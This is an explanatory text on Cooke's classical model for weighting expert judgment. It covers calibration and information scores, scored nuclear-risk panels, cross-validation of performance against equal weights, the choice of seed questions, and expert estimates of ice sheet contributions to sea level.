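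Suppose that experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. The table shows where the true values fall.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The calculation for A is

T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.1386 − 0.0942) ≈ 0.89

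and for B it is

T = 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × (1.0751 − 0.3244) ≈ 15.0

Six of B's ten ranges missed the true value, which would hardly ever happen to a well-calibrated expert. A's score is the highest possible with ten seeds, because the number of true values in each interval must be a whole number. Ranges that are too wide also lower the score. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five on each side of the median, would score only about 0.55.

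In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) advise against reading much into the difference between two good scores. They compare an expert who scores 0.83 with another who gives the same answers except for four medians, which are exactly right. The second expert scores only 0.39, because the method counts a value equal to the median as lying below it. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few seeds. A's result is as close to the expected shares as ten seeds allow, so A's exact p-value is 1 rather than 0.83. The gap between A and B is far too large for either problem to matter.

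### The information score

An expert could achieve good calibration with very wide ranges, so the model also scores how concentrated the answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% at both ends. This is the background range. The expert's probability is then spread evenly within each of the four intervals, and the score compares the result with a distribution that is flat across the whole background range:

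I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the background range that interval i takes up. If the answers differ by factors of thousands, the analyst measures this share on a logarithmic scale. An expert's information score is the average of I over the questions.

Suppose the background range is 0 to 100. An expert with quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 divides it into intervals covering 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, which gives a score of 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 raise the score to 1.15. Hanea and Nane show that more widely spread quantiles can score as high. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because this expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

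The true value affects the information score only through the background range. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow will still score well on it, and only the calibration score will show the mistake.

### From scores to weights

Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff α:

w = calibration × information, if calibration ≥ α

w = 0, if calibration < α

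The analyst then divides the weights by their total so that they add up to one.

Suppose that B is twice as informative as A, with an information score of 2 against A's 1. A's weight before division is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83, and B's is 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036. A therefore gets 99.6% of the total and B gets 0.4%, or nothing if the cutoff is above 0.0018. B would have to be about 460 times as informative as A to match its weight, but according to Cooke and Goossens, information scores on a typical panel with 20 seeds seldom vary by more than a factor of three, while calibration scores vary by a factor of 10,000. Information scores therefore mainly affect the relative weights of experts with similar calibration.

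The weights go into a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x) / Σ wₑ

The sum runs over the experts, and fₑ is expert e's probability density. Cooke calls the pooled distribution the "decision maker". Averaging the distributions gives a different result from averaging the ends of the experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 5 to 25, another's is 40 to 60 and they have equal weight, the pooled 90% range is about 6 to 59. The pooled distribution still shows the disagreement, whereas averaging the ends would give 22.5 to 42.5, a compromise that neither expert believes.

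#### Choosing the cutoff

The pooled distribution also has 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question, so the analyst can score it as if it were another expert. The analyst can then choose the cutoff by trial, first including everyone, then leaving out the expert with the lowest calibration score, then the next lowest, and so on until only the expert with the highest score remains. The analyst keeps the cutoff whose pooled distribution has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

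In one variant, an expert's weight differs between questions because the analyst multiplies the calibration score by the information score for that question instead of the average information score. Experts can then reduce their influence on a question they know little about by giving a wide range. The dispersion panel, discussed below, used this variant.

Cooke (2016) reports in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that weights optimized by computer for the best pooled score generally do not reflect how well the individual experts performed. In a study of Dutch office rents, for example, pooling the best-calibrated expert with the third-best would have scored higher than the best alone, but only if the second-best was left out. The classical model does not allow this because it includes every expert above the cutoff.

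### Why honest answers pay in the long run

Experts who know they will be scored may be tempted to misstate their beliefs, and some scoring rules encourage this. Suppose an expert believes that three possible outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and will receive a score equal to the probability stated for the outcome that occurs. Stating these beliefs gives an expected score of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, but claiming to be certain of the first outcome raises it to 0.60. Under a "strictly proper" rule, experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe.

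The classical model has this property in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows. Suppose an expert narrows all the ranges to gain information, so that by their own reckoning 20% of the true values will fall outside them instead of 10%. The shares in the four intervals will then tend towards 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. With ten seeds, these shares score 0.83, as A's did. With 100 seeds, the same shares make T ten times as large, and the score drops to 0.03. As more seeds are added, the score keeps falling towards zero while the gain in information stays the same. Once the score drops below the cutoff, the expert loses all influence. Experts who make their ranges too wide do no better, because they lose information as well as calibration.

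The long run may require more seed questions than any real panel uses. With ten seed questions, a modest exaggeration lowers an expert's score only slightly, and with luck raises it. Cooke says in *Building on Foundations* that gaming the system is theoretically possible but would be easy to spot, and that in all its studies his group suspected only one expert of letting business interests influence the answers. But slight exaggeration would look much like ordinary overconfidence.

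Some choices in the model also don't follow from any theorem, such as extending the background range by 10%. Cooke accepts this and compares the method to a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws although nobody could derive its design from them. On this view, critics should judge the method by how well it performs.

### How the panels scored

Seven of the eight panels in Cooke and Goossens's summary have scores. The table gives the calibration scores of the pooled distributions with equal weights and with performance weights. The last column shows how many experts influenced the performance-weighted result.

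| Panel | Seeds | Equal weights | Performance weights | Experts with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of the plume | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 3 of 8 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 1 of 8 |
| Wet deposition (by rain) | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 3 of 7 |
| Transfer through animals | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 of 7 |
| Transfer through soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 4 of 4 |
| Dose inside the body | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 2 of 6 |
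| Early health effects | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 7 of 7 |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because using more seed questions makes the test stricter. Within each row, the comparison favours performance weights, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to calculate the scores. Researchers dispute whether the advantage holds on other questions.

On the dispersion panel, the best individual expert scored 0.13 and five of the eight scored 0.01 or less. The pool of the best three was better calibrated than any individual expert and more informative than the equal-weight pool. It therefore avoided the usual trade-off between being right often enough and being precise.

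All seven experts on the early health panel scored 0.0001, yet their weighted pool scored 0.23. This can happen when overconfident experts give narrow ranges in different places, so that together they cover true values that each of them misses. But the pooled result was very vague, with an information score of 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 1.38 for the individual experts.

#### Dry deposition

In dry deposition, airborne material settles on surfaces without rain. The seeds were settling speeds measured under conditions slightly different from those in the study. One of the eight experts scored 0.52, and none of the others scored above 0.001. The cutoff chosen by trial gave that expert all the weight.

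The equal-weight pool did badly because 13 of the 14 true values were above its median. If each value had an even chance of being above the median, 13 or more would be above it less than once in 1,000 trials. As a group, the experts thought that material settles more slowly than it does. Averaging does not correct an error that most of the panel shares, and here the other answers outweighed the one set that fitted the measurements.

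Relying on a single person is risky, however. Cooke and Goossens tested this by removing one expert at a time and repeating the calculation. The calibration score dropped from 0.52 to 0.05 without the top expert, but didn't change when any of the others was removed. They describe the robustness of the result as marginal.

#### Soil and plants

On the soil panel, all four experts scored 0.0001, as did both the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools. The test was strict because it used 31 seed questions, but that only partly explains the low scores. When Cooke and Goossens recalculated the scores as if there had been ten seed questions, the performance-weighted pool still scored only 0.04 and the equal-weighted pool 0.01.

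The guide shows the answers to four of the seed questions. In two of them, the true value was below every expert's 5% quantile. No weighting could have corrected this, because any weighted average of the experts' distributions would also give values that low a probability of less than 5%. Pooling made up for individual experts' errors in the early health panel only because those experts were wrong in different ways.

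Cooke and Goossens re-examined the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and in 2008 attributed the failure to the small number of experts and bad luck. Bad luck in who was on the panel may be part of the explanation. Bad luck in where the true values fell is not a good explanation, because a score of 0.0001 means that such luck is very unlikely. The seed questions did reveal the failure, and without them the soil panel's 244 distributions would have looked as authoritative as those of the other panels.

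#### A panel that nobody could score

The eighth panel estimated late health effects, mainly cancers. Its seed questions concerned the follow-up of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, with results due in 2001. The guide classifies such questions as the best kind of seed, because they come from the experts' own field and no expert can have read answers that do not yet exist. The drawback is that scoring has to wait for the results. The guide appeared in 1999 without scores for this panel, and the 2008 table of Delft studies does not include the panel.

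### Why the official results used equal weights

Despite these scores, the two commissions used equal weights in the official study. Goossens and colleagues give only "programmatic reasons" for this, while Cooke and Goossens describe the choice as political consensus. Equal weights suited a project with sponsors on two continents, because neither sponsor had to explain to its own experts why their judgments counted for less.

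The drawback of equal weighting was that it produced wide distributions, because the pool has to cover all the experts' ranges when they disagree. For resuspension, in which wind or other disturbance lifts settled material back into the air, the pooled range spanned a factor of more than 10,000. The pool can be wide even when experts agree on the median. On one question about leukaemia deaths, most of the eight medians were close together, but two experts gave very low 5% quantiles, which largely determined the lower end of the pooled range.

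The panel on late health effects put the lifetime risk of fatal cancer from a high dose, delivered quickly, at 10.2% per gray (a unit of absorbed radiation), with a 90% range from 3.5% to 28.5%. Four existing estimates, three from expert committees and one from the COSYMA program, ran only from 5.0% to 12.1%. Cooke and Goossens point out that the spread of such published estimates does not measure uncertainty. Each is a best guess, like the answers of RAND's bombing panel, and all four could be wrong in the same direction. The panel's wider range may well be more realistic, but without seed scores nobody can tell whether it is the right width.

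Cooke and Goossens do not object to equal weights if the resulting pool is acceptably calibrated. By that standard, the choice was defensible for dispersion, animals and internal dose, where equal weights scored between 0.11 and 0.55. It is hard to defend for dry and wet deposition. For the sake of political consensus, the project based its official distributions there on equal-weight pools that scored 0.001, even though its own data showed that the same experts' answers, weighted differently, scored 0.52 and 0.25.

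### Experts with zero weight

Clients often balk at inviting a distinguished scientist, paying for weeks of work and then giving the answers no weight. Cooke and Goossens's standard reply is that "Zero weight does not mean zero value". They argue that the other experts have already contributed what this expert knows, and that including another set of answers would only add noise. The analyst can also use the unweighted experts to check how robust the result is, by testing what would happen if a weighted expert had been unavailable. Hanea and Nane add that every expert helps to set the background range, so removing one entirely can change the others' scores.

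This reply works well for the animal panel. The expert with all the weight had a calibration score of 0.75. Another scored 0.64 and was slightly more informative, but got no weight. When Cooke and Goossens removed the first expert, the second took over and the pool still scored 0.64, so the panel clearly had knowledge that the original weighting left unused. But the scores rested on as few as six seed questions, and a gap between 0.75 and 0.64 is much too small to show that one expert is better than the other. Because that gap gave one expert all the influence, the choice between their answers was close to arbitrary where they disagreed on a target question.

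For dry deposition, the reply is less convincing. The seven unweighted experts' answers fitted the measurements far worse than the eighth's, so they were not simply repeating what the eighth knew. They received no weight because they scored badly, and telling the client so would be more candid. They were also a poor substitute for the top expert, given how far the score dropped without that expert.

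Cooke and Goossens attribute poor scores to a lack of practice in expressing uncertainty as probabilities, which scientific training does not teach. A poor score therefore does not necessarily mean that the expert's science is poor. The written explanations preserve each expert's scientific reasoning for readers, whatever weight the expert's numbers receive.

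## The record of scored panels and the dispute over weighting

The nuclear panels are among the 45 in the Delft collection, which Cooke and Goossens compiled in 2008 so that other researchers could compare ways of combining experts' judgments. Performance weights scored better than equal weights on most of the panels. Researchers still dispute how much of that advantage would hold on new questions and whether it justifies the work of writing seed questions.

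### Results on the 45 panels

Cooke and Goossens compared the performance-weighted pool, the equal-weighted pool and the best single expert on each panel's seed questions. They ranked the three by a combined score, the product of the calibration and information scores. Performance weighting beat both alternatives on 27 panels. On another 15, one expert received all the weight, so the performance-weighted pool was identical to that expert's answers. The best expert beat both pools on two panels, and equal weighting came first on one panel, which was about ammonia.

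Equal weights usually scored worse than performance weights because they produced wide ranges. On a panel about sulphur trioxide, for example, both pools had a calibration score of 0.14, but the information score was 3.9 with performance weights and 2.1 with equal weights. Poor calibration was less common. The equal-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.05 or less on 7 of the 45 panels, compared with 12 for the best expert.

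Most individual experts did far worse than the pools. A 2018 review by Colson and Cooke covers 33 later studies from 2006 to March 2015. Of the 320 experts in these studies, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. Yet about four in five studies had at least one expert above 0.05. Colleagues' opinions are a poor way to identify the better-calibrated experts. In six panels that Burgman and colleagues examined in 2011, experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publications but not performance.

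The choice of weights can change the uncertainty ranges even when it hardly changes the best guess. In the study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, performance weighting gave weight to only two of the nine experts. Its medians were similar to those from equal weighting, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights. Equal weighting was also less well calibrated on the seed questions, with a score of 0.04 against 0.93 for performance weighting.

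### Why this comparison flatters performance weights

Suppose eight people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. The best of them will get about seven right on average, but can expect to get only five right on the next ten. The first score is therefore a poor measure of the best guesser's skill, because that person was picked for a lucky result.

The 2008 comparison has the same weakness, because the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Trying different cutoffs makes this worse, since the analyst keeps whichever pool scores highest on those questions. One option is to give the best-calibrated expert all the weight, so performance weighting could hardly score worse than the best expert.

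Checking the pools against the target questions would avoid the problem, but their answers became available for only two of the 45 panels and none of the 33 later ones. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions (the training set) and comparing the pools on the rest (the test set).

### Cross-validation from 2008 to 2019

Robert Clemen raised the question of fresh data in 2008, and Lin and Cheng, Cooke, and Eggstaff and colleagues followed with larger tests. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed this work and tested the 33 later studies. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies.

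| Test | Panels | Seeds held back for testing | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | One at a time | Ahead on 9 |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | 28 | One at a time | Significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | Half | Ahead in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Every possible split | Ahead on 45 |
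| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | 20% | Ahead on 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 20% | Ahead on 42 |

The early tests, which were the least favourable to performance weights, left out one seed, recalculated the weights from the others and checked the pool on the missing seed. Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against performance weights. In an example that Colson and Cooke repeat, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts deserve equal weight and the pooled chance of heads should be 50%. If the analyst leaves out a tail, the other nine results contain more heads than tails. The first expert then gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the pool always gives the missing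 result less than a 50% chance. The example shows how the bias can arise, but it has only two experts, both badly wrong, so it gives little idea of how large the bias was on real panels.

Eggstaff and colleagues instead tried every way of dividing the seeds into a training set, used to weight the experts, and a test set, used to score the pools. Ten seeds allow 1,022 divisions, and in some of them a single seed sets all the weights. Colson and Cooke preferred to train on 80% of the seeds. With too few training seeds, good experts can't be distinguished from bad ones and the weights look nothing like those of the actual study, but some seeds must be kept for testing because too small a test set can't show a difference between pools. For a study with ten seeds, they trained on eight and tested on two, and averaged the scores over all 45 ways of doing so.

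Performance weights had a smaller advantage on held-back seeds. In the 33 studies, the combined score with performance weights was typically 3.4 times the score with equal weights when the same seeds were used to set the weights and to score the result, and 1.4 times on held-back seeds. Panels varied widely around that average, with a ratio of 0.44 for a panel on surgical procedures in San Diego and about 7.5 for one on errors by flight crews. Across the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 1.6.

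The tests in the table are not fully independent, because the 49 studies include the 33, and Eggstaff's 62 overlap with both. The 80% rule is also one of the choices more favourable to performance weights. When results are averaged over all training sizes, performance weights were ahead on 23 of the 33 panels instead of 26. Colson and Cooke removed the duplicates, averaged the same way, and found performance weights ahead on 54 of 73 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 40,000 trials, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Cooke invented performance weighting and co-wrote the two latest tests, but the data are public.

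### Narrower ranges that miss more often

Performance weights do better than equal weights on the combined score but worse on calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-back seeds was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Colson and Cooke consider differences of this size small, because the calibration scores of experts on the same panel often differ by a factor of 10,000.

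On a test with two seeds, a pool would score about 0.54 on average if its 90% ranges contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 0.43 if they contained it 75% of the time. Tests with three seeds give nearly the same percentages. By this rough estimate, which assumes that the ranges' only fault is being too narrow, ranges from equal weights contain the true value close to 90% of the time, while those from performance weights fall well short of that.

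However, performance weights gave about twice the information score of equal weights in the 33 studies. Halving the width of an expert's range roughly doubles this score, as in the earlier example (from 0.55 to 1.15). The client therefore gets a range about half as wide, but it contains the truth 75% of the time instead of 88%. If errors follow a normal distribution, widening the range by about a third would restore 88% coverage and still leave it about two thirds as wide as the equal-weighted one. So the weights seem to pick out better-informed experts, but the resulting pool is overconfident.

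Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. Someone setting a safety margin for a dam has more to lose if the true value falls outside the range than if the range is wide, and could reasonably prefer equal weights. A combined score that multiplies calibration by information treats doubling one as equal to doubling the other, but clients don't have to accept that equivalence.

### The case for equal weights

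In a 2015 debate in *Risk Analysis*, Bolger and Rowe argued that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on, and recommended discussion among the experts instead. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues respond to this debate with data from a forecasting tournament.

If Bolger and Rowe are right, differences in scores on a panel are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers. For each seed question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times for each study. If only luck separates the real experts, the real panel should resemble the shuffled ones. On 20 of the 49 panels, however, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas chance would produce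 two or three such cases.

The shuffling test shows that an expert's answers to different seeds have something in common, but that may not be a general skill. Seeds on the same panel often resemble one another, so one wrong assumption can make many of an expert's answers wrong and the expert look consistently bad. If the target questions don't depend on that assumption, the low score is a poor reason to ignore the expert.

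Even if some experts are reliably better than others, a particular study may fail to identify the best ones. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues held back three seed questions at a time, eight experts received weight in at least one trial. Seven of those eight had no weight in some trials and all of it in others, depending on which questions were held back. The researchers acknowledge that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but does not validate the weights of any one panel.

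The tournament provides a test over a longer period. From 2011, participants gave probabilities for political, economic and military events. Each year from the third, the organisers put the previous year's best performers into one group without telling them. These groups did better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2013–14, using classical-model weights within the best group improved the results slightly more, but again not significantly. The results are in the direction Cooke would predict, but they are weak evidence.

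*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, also describes advantages of equal weights before testing both methods. In a diverse group, errors tend to cancel, even when some members are biased. The analyst needs no seed questions and can include people whose credentials look modest. In the test, 58 experts in eight groups predicted 13 results of future monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef. Compared with equal weights, performance weights left the typical calibration score unchanged at 0.36 or slightly lowered it, but narrowed the ranges by about 10% of the background range. The test measured this modest gain on the same questions that set the weights, so it would probably be smaller on new questions.

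Errors do not cancel when most of a panel shares them, and on the dry deposition panel only the seeds revealed such an error. Seeds are therefore useful even to a client who plans to weight everyone equally, because they test the pool as well as the individual experts. Colson and Cooke suggest cross-validating each study and considering equal weights if performance weights lose their advantage on held-back seeds. This seems sensible, although with ten seeds the result will often be unclear.

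### Averaging distributions or quantiles

Equal weighting can mean two calculations. In the cross-validation tests, it meant averaging the experts' probability distributions. Many analysts average the quantiles instead, taking the mean of the experts' 5% values, then of their 50% values, and so on. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler defended this method in 2013 because averaged distributions can be very wide.

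Averaging quantiles hides disagreement, as in the earlier example of two experts with separate ranges. The resulting range is as wide as the experts' ranges are on average, however far apart those ranges are.

In 18 of the 33 later studies, averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05, while the lowest score for averaged distributions in any study was 0.04. Averaged quantiles were more informative in all but one study, but this made up for their poor calibration in only ten. Averaging quantiles also gave less accurate best guesses. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians was typically about 1.3 times as far from the truth as the median of the averaged distributions.

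The reef study found the same pattern with a simpler measure. In the typical group, the 90% ranges from averaged quantiles contained 77% of the true values, compared with 85% for averaged distributions. Averaging quantiles might suit a panel whose members all give ranges that are too wide, but few scored panels are like that. Equal weights were well calibrated in the cross-validation tests, but those tests averaged distributions, so their results can't be cited to support a study that averages quantiles.

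### Good and bad seed questions

All these tests assume that an expert who does well on the seeds will also do well on the targets. In one study in the Delft collection, the analysts could check this assumption. Five employees of a property investor (three portfolio managers and two risk analysts) gave quantiles for the rents of buildings that the firm managed. The 16 seeds were quarterly indices of prime office rents in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht. The calibration score on these seeds was 0.33 with performance weights and 0.06 with equal weights.

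A year later the actual rents of 15 target properties became known. Cooke and Goossens added them to the seeds, and the scores became 0.82 and 0.005. Adding the targets widened the gap, but this was not a fully independent test because the same 31 values were also used to set the weights. The seeds worked well because they concerned the same market, the same kind of quantity and nearly the same period as the targets. The weights were still unstable, since leaving out any one of eight seeds changed the pool about as much as the experts differed among themselves.

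#### Dike water levels

In a Dutch study, 17 experts estimated how far measured water levels would depart from a model's predictions. The target questions were about water more than 3.5 metres above the baseline, and the seed questions were about levels around 2 metres, for which measurements existed. The two sets of questions were similar in subject, but a client still had to believe that someone who understands the model's errors in moderately high water also understands them in an extreme flood.

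The experts were scored against 47 measured values, but several came from the same station, and the experts had given one answer per station. The calibration score assumes independent questions. If an expert misjudges one station, several true values can fall outside the expert's range together, and one mistake counts as several. Cooke and Goossens therefore counted the 47 values as 10 when comparing the study with others.

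This "effective number" of seeds greatly affects the score. Shares of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% score 0.83 with ten seeds but only 0.24 with 47. Analysts also lower the number when someone skips questions, so that everyone on the panel faces an equally strict test.

#### Space debris

Seven experts estimated how much debris would be in orbit over the next ten years. The analysts used yearly counts of tracked particles entering orbit from 1961 to 1986 as seeds. The experts did not know these figures and assumed steady growth, but the counts rose and fell almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call the choice of seeds unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

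This would not have been apparent from the scores alone. The two pools had calibration scores of 0.78 and 0.90, among the better results in the collection, because their very wide ranges covered the erratic numbers. The analysts had also chosen the effective number of seeds, 18 out of 26, to give the pool the best result, a practice they later abandoned. A good score therefore means little until someone has checked that the seed questions require the same expertise as the target questions.

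Experts can also be well calibrated, meaning that they know how uncertain they are, without having any special knowledge. In a panel on the Amsterdam stock index, experts predicted the next opening price each day at closing time, so the seed variables were exactly the quantities of interest. They achieved a calibration score of 0.95, but their predictions were no better than a simple historical average, presumably because the closing price already reflected whatever they knew.

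#### General-knowledge questions

General-knowledge questions would take much less work, because one set could serve every panel. The evidence that they don't predict performance in an expert's own field comes from a 1988 paper by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs. Later papers from the same group still rely on this one source, so it would be useful to repeat the study. If the result holds, it also limits what we can learn about panels of specialists from RAND's experiments with almanac questions.

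#### Practical advice

Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the target questions and have the same format. The seeds should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert can't form a judgment, and at least two people who know the field should review them. The researchers also prefer questions about future measurements, because experts who work from home can sometimes find existing data, as happened in another of the team's studies.

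Hemming and colleagues found this advice difficult to follow even on the Great Barrier Reef, which scientists monitor closely, because they struggled to find enough measurements that would appear within three to six months. Two of their questions concerned counts that turned out to be zero. The method needs three different quantiles, so the team had replaced experts' zeros with tiny positive numbers. A true value of zero then fell outside every range. Correcting this raised the typical share of true values inside the equal-weighted ranges from 85% to 90%. The team advises against using such counts as seeds.

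### Cost and size of a study

Most of the Delft studies took between one and three person-months. Seed questions account for part of that time, but Cooke and colleagues report that most of the effort usually goes into wording clear target questions, which any serious panel needs. They consider qualified analysts harder to find than time or money. An interview should last no more than half a day, and experts tire after about two hours, so each additional seed question leaves less time for the targets.

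Remote interviews are cheaper than in-person ones but may produce worse answers. The World Health Organization used them for a large set of panels on foodborne disease, and those experts scored lower than experts in the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke think the remote format could be the reason, though nobody has compared the two formats on these panels.

Studies with the classical model usually have 10 to 15 seeds. In the 33 studies, which had between 7 and 17, the number of seeds had no visible relation to how well performance weights did on held-back questions. Ten seeds are enough to identify an expert who misses the true value half the time, but too few to rank the experts who do reasonably well or to show whether a pool's 90% ranges contain 90% of true values or only 75%.

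With equal weights, Hemming and colleagues put the useful group size at 5 to 12 people, beyond which each additional member improves the result less. Performance weighting depends more on having at least one or two well-calibrated members. About 27% of the experts in the 33 studies scored above 0.05. If each expert independently had that chance, a panel of four would include such a person 72% of the time and a panel of ten 96% of the time. The actual record is worse than this suggests, since about a fifth of the studies had nobody above 0.05 even though most panels had more than four members. On some subjects everyone does badly, so recruiting more people from the same field may not help.

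*Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis by de Nooy (2025), suggests using more experts and seed questions. De Nooy removed experts and seeds one at a time from 49 studies and recalculated the calibration scores. With performance weights, the scores became steady once a panel had about 21 experts. They also became steadier with about 17 seeds, but only in the variant that sets separate weights for each question. However, few of the studies were that large, and a steady score is partly automatic on a big panel. If one expert out of 21 has all the weight, removing any of the other 20 will usually change nothing. The thesis is therefore a reason to check how much a result depends on each expert, but not to require 21 of them.

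## Ice sheets and sea level: expert judgment about the year 2100 and beyond

In 2018, 22 ice sheet specialists estimated how much Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The organisers scored them on 16 seed questions from glaciology. Cross-validation can show whether experts who do well on some seed questions also do well on others of the same kind, but not whether that skill extends to a world several degrees warmer.

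The ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by about 65 metres. Satellites have tracked their total mass only since 1992, so it is hard to separate a lasting trend from natural variation. It is also hard to model how ice flows into the sea and breaks up.

### The 2013 study and its critics

*An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) reports a survey that preceded the 2018 panel, in which 13 experts answered the same questions in 2010 and again in 2012. They estimated how fast Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each be raising sea level in 2100. The pooled median for the three together was 5.4 millimetres a year.

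The headline result, however, was the total rise from 2010 to 2100, with a median of 29 cm and a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. To calculate it, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would rise in a straight line from 0.9 millimetres a year, which gives an average of about 3.2 millimetres a year over the 90 years. They themselves also chose the correlations between the ice sheets, such as 0.7 for Greenland and West Antarctica.

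De Vries and van de Wal (2015) repeated the calculation in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* and found that the upper end depended heavily on the curve fitted to each ice sheet's three quantiles. The experts had not been asked to estimate the curve's minimum value, and different choices of minimum gave 95% quantiles from 70 to 117 cm for the same answers. Antarctic projections in *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* were also sensitive to how analysts turned the experts' answers into distributions, especially in the tails.

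De Vries and van de Wal also objected that performance weights hid how widely the experts disagreed. Their own method gave every expert equal influence and lowered the 95% quantile to 53 cm. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (2016), Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that this method amounts to averaging quantiles, which has a poor record on scored panels. That is a good reason to reject the 53 cm figure, but the result still depends on the choice of curve, and Bamber and his colleagues accepted that other curves were possible. In *Response to commentary* (2016), de Vries and van de Wal added that only five of the 13 experts had more than negligible weight.

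Those weights came from four seed questions, fewer than Bamber and Aspinall wanted. With four seeds, an expert whose 90% ranges miss two of the true values can still have a calibration score of 0.25. This happens if one true value falls above its range, one falls below, and the other two fall inside, one above the expert's median and one below.

### What the experts estimated in 2018

In the next study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked experts to estimate the cumulative rise directly, had them judge the correlations, and used four times as many seed questions as the previous study. They held two workshops, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine.

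An ice sheet gains mass through accumulation, mainly snowfall. It loses mass through runoff of meltwater and through discharge, which is ice flowing into the sea. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each process on each ice sheet. One question, for example, asked how many millimetres runoff from Greenland would contribute to sea level by 2100, relative to 2000–2010, if the world were 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The analysts then calculated each ice sheet's contribution as

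discharge + runoff − accumulation

where each term is the change from the 2000–2010 average. Finally, they added the rise that would occur if losses simply continued at the 2000–2010 rate, which is about 8 cm by 2100.

The experts did this for two warming paths, which level off in 2100 at 2 °C and 5 °C. Because the organisers specified temperatures instead of emissions, the glaciologists did not have to judge how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. They discussed the questions as a group but answered in private. On the second day they saw preliminary pooled results, and few changed their answers.

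Some specialists misread questions even with the organisers in the room. The analysts discarded two experts' answers because one had used a different definition of the processes and the other a different baseline. Four experts had counted all discharged ice towards sea level rise, although seawater fills part of the space it leaves. One of the four had a large weight, so the analysts corrected that expert's answers using an ice sheet model.

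### Adding up uncertain quantities

Adding the 95% quantiles of the parts gives the 95% quantile of the total only if the parts are always extreme together. Runoff and discharge each have a 5% chance of exceeding their 95% quantiles. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 0.25%. If discharge has a 50% chance of exceeding its quantile when runoff does, the chance that both do is 2.5%.

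For each pair of processes, the organisers therefore asked how likely one was to be above its median if the other was above its own, and then asked the same question about their 95% quantiles. The second question matters because two glaciers might vary independently in ordinary years but both lose ice rapidly in extreme warming. The usual Gaussian model of correlation doesn't capture this, because in it the link between two quantities fades as their values become more extreme.

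Three processes on each of three ice sheets give nine quantities, which form 36 pairs, too many to ask about. Bamber and colleagues explain in the supplement that they chose ten pairs and three links between ice sheets. They asked only about 2100 on the 5 °C path and applied the answers to every date and both paths. They built a joint distribution for each expert, drew samples from it, and added up the processes in each sample before pooling the experts' totals.

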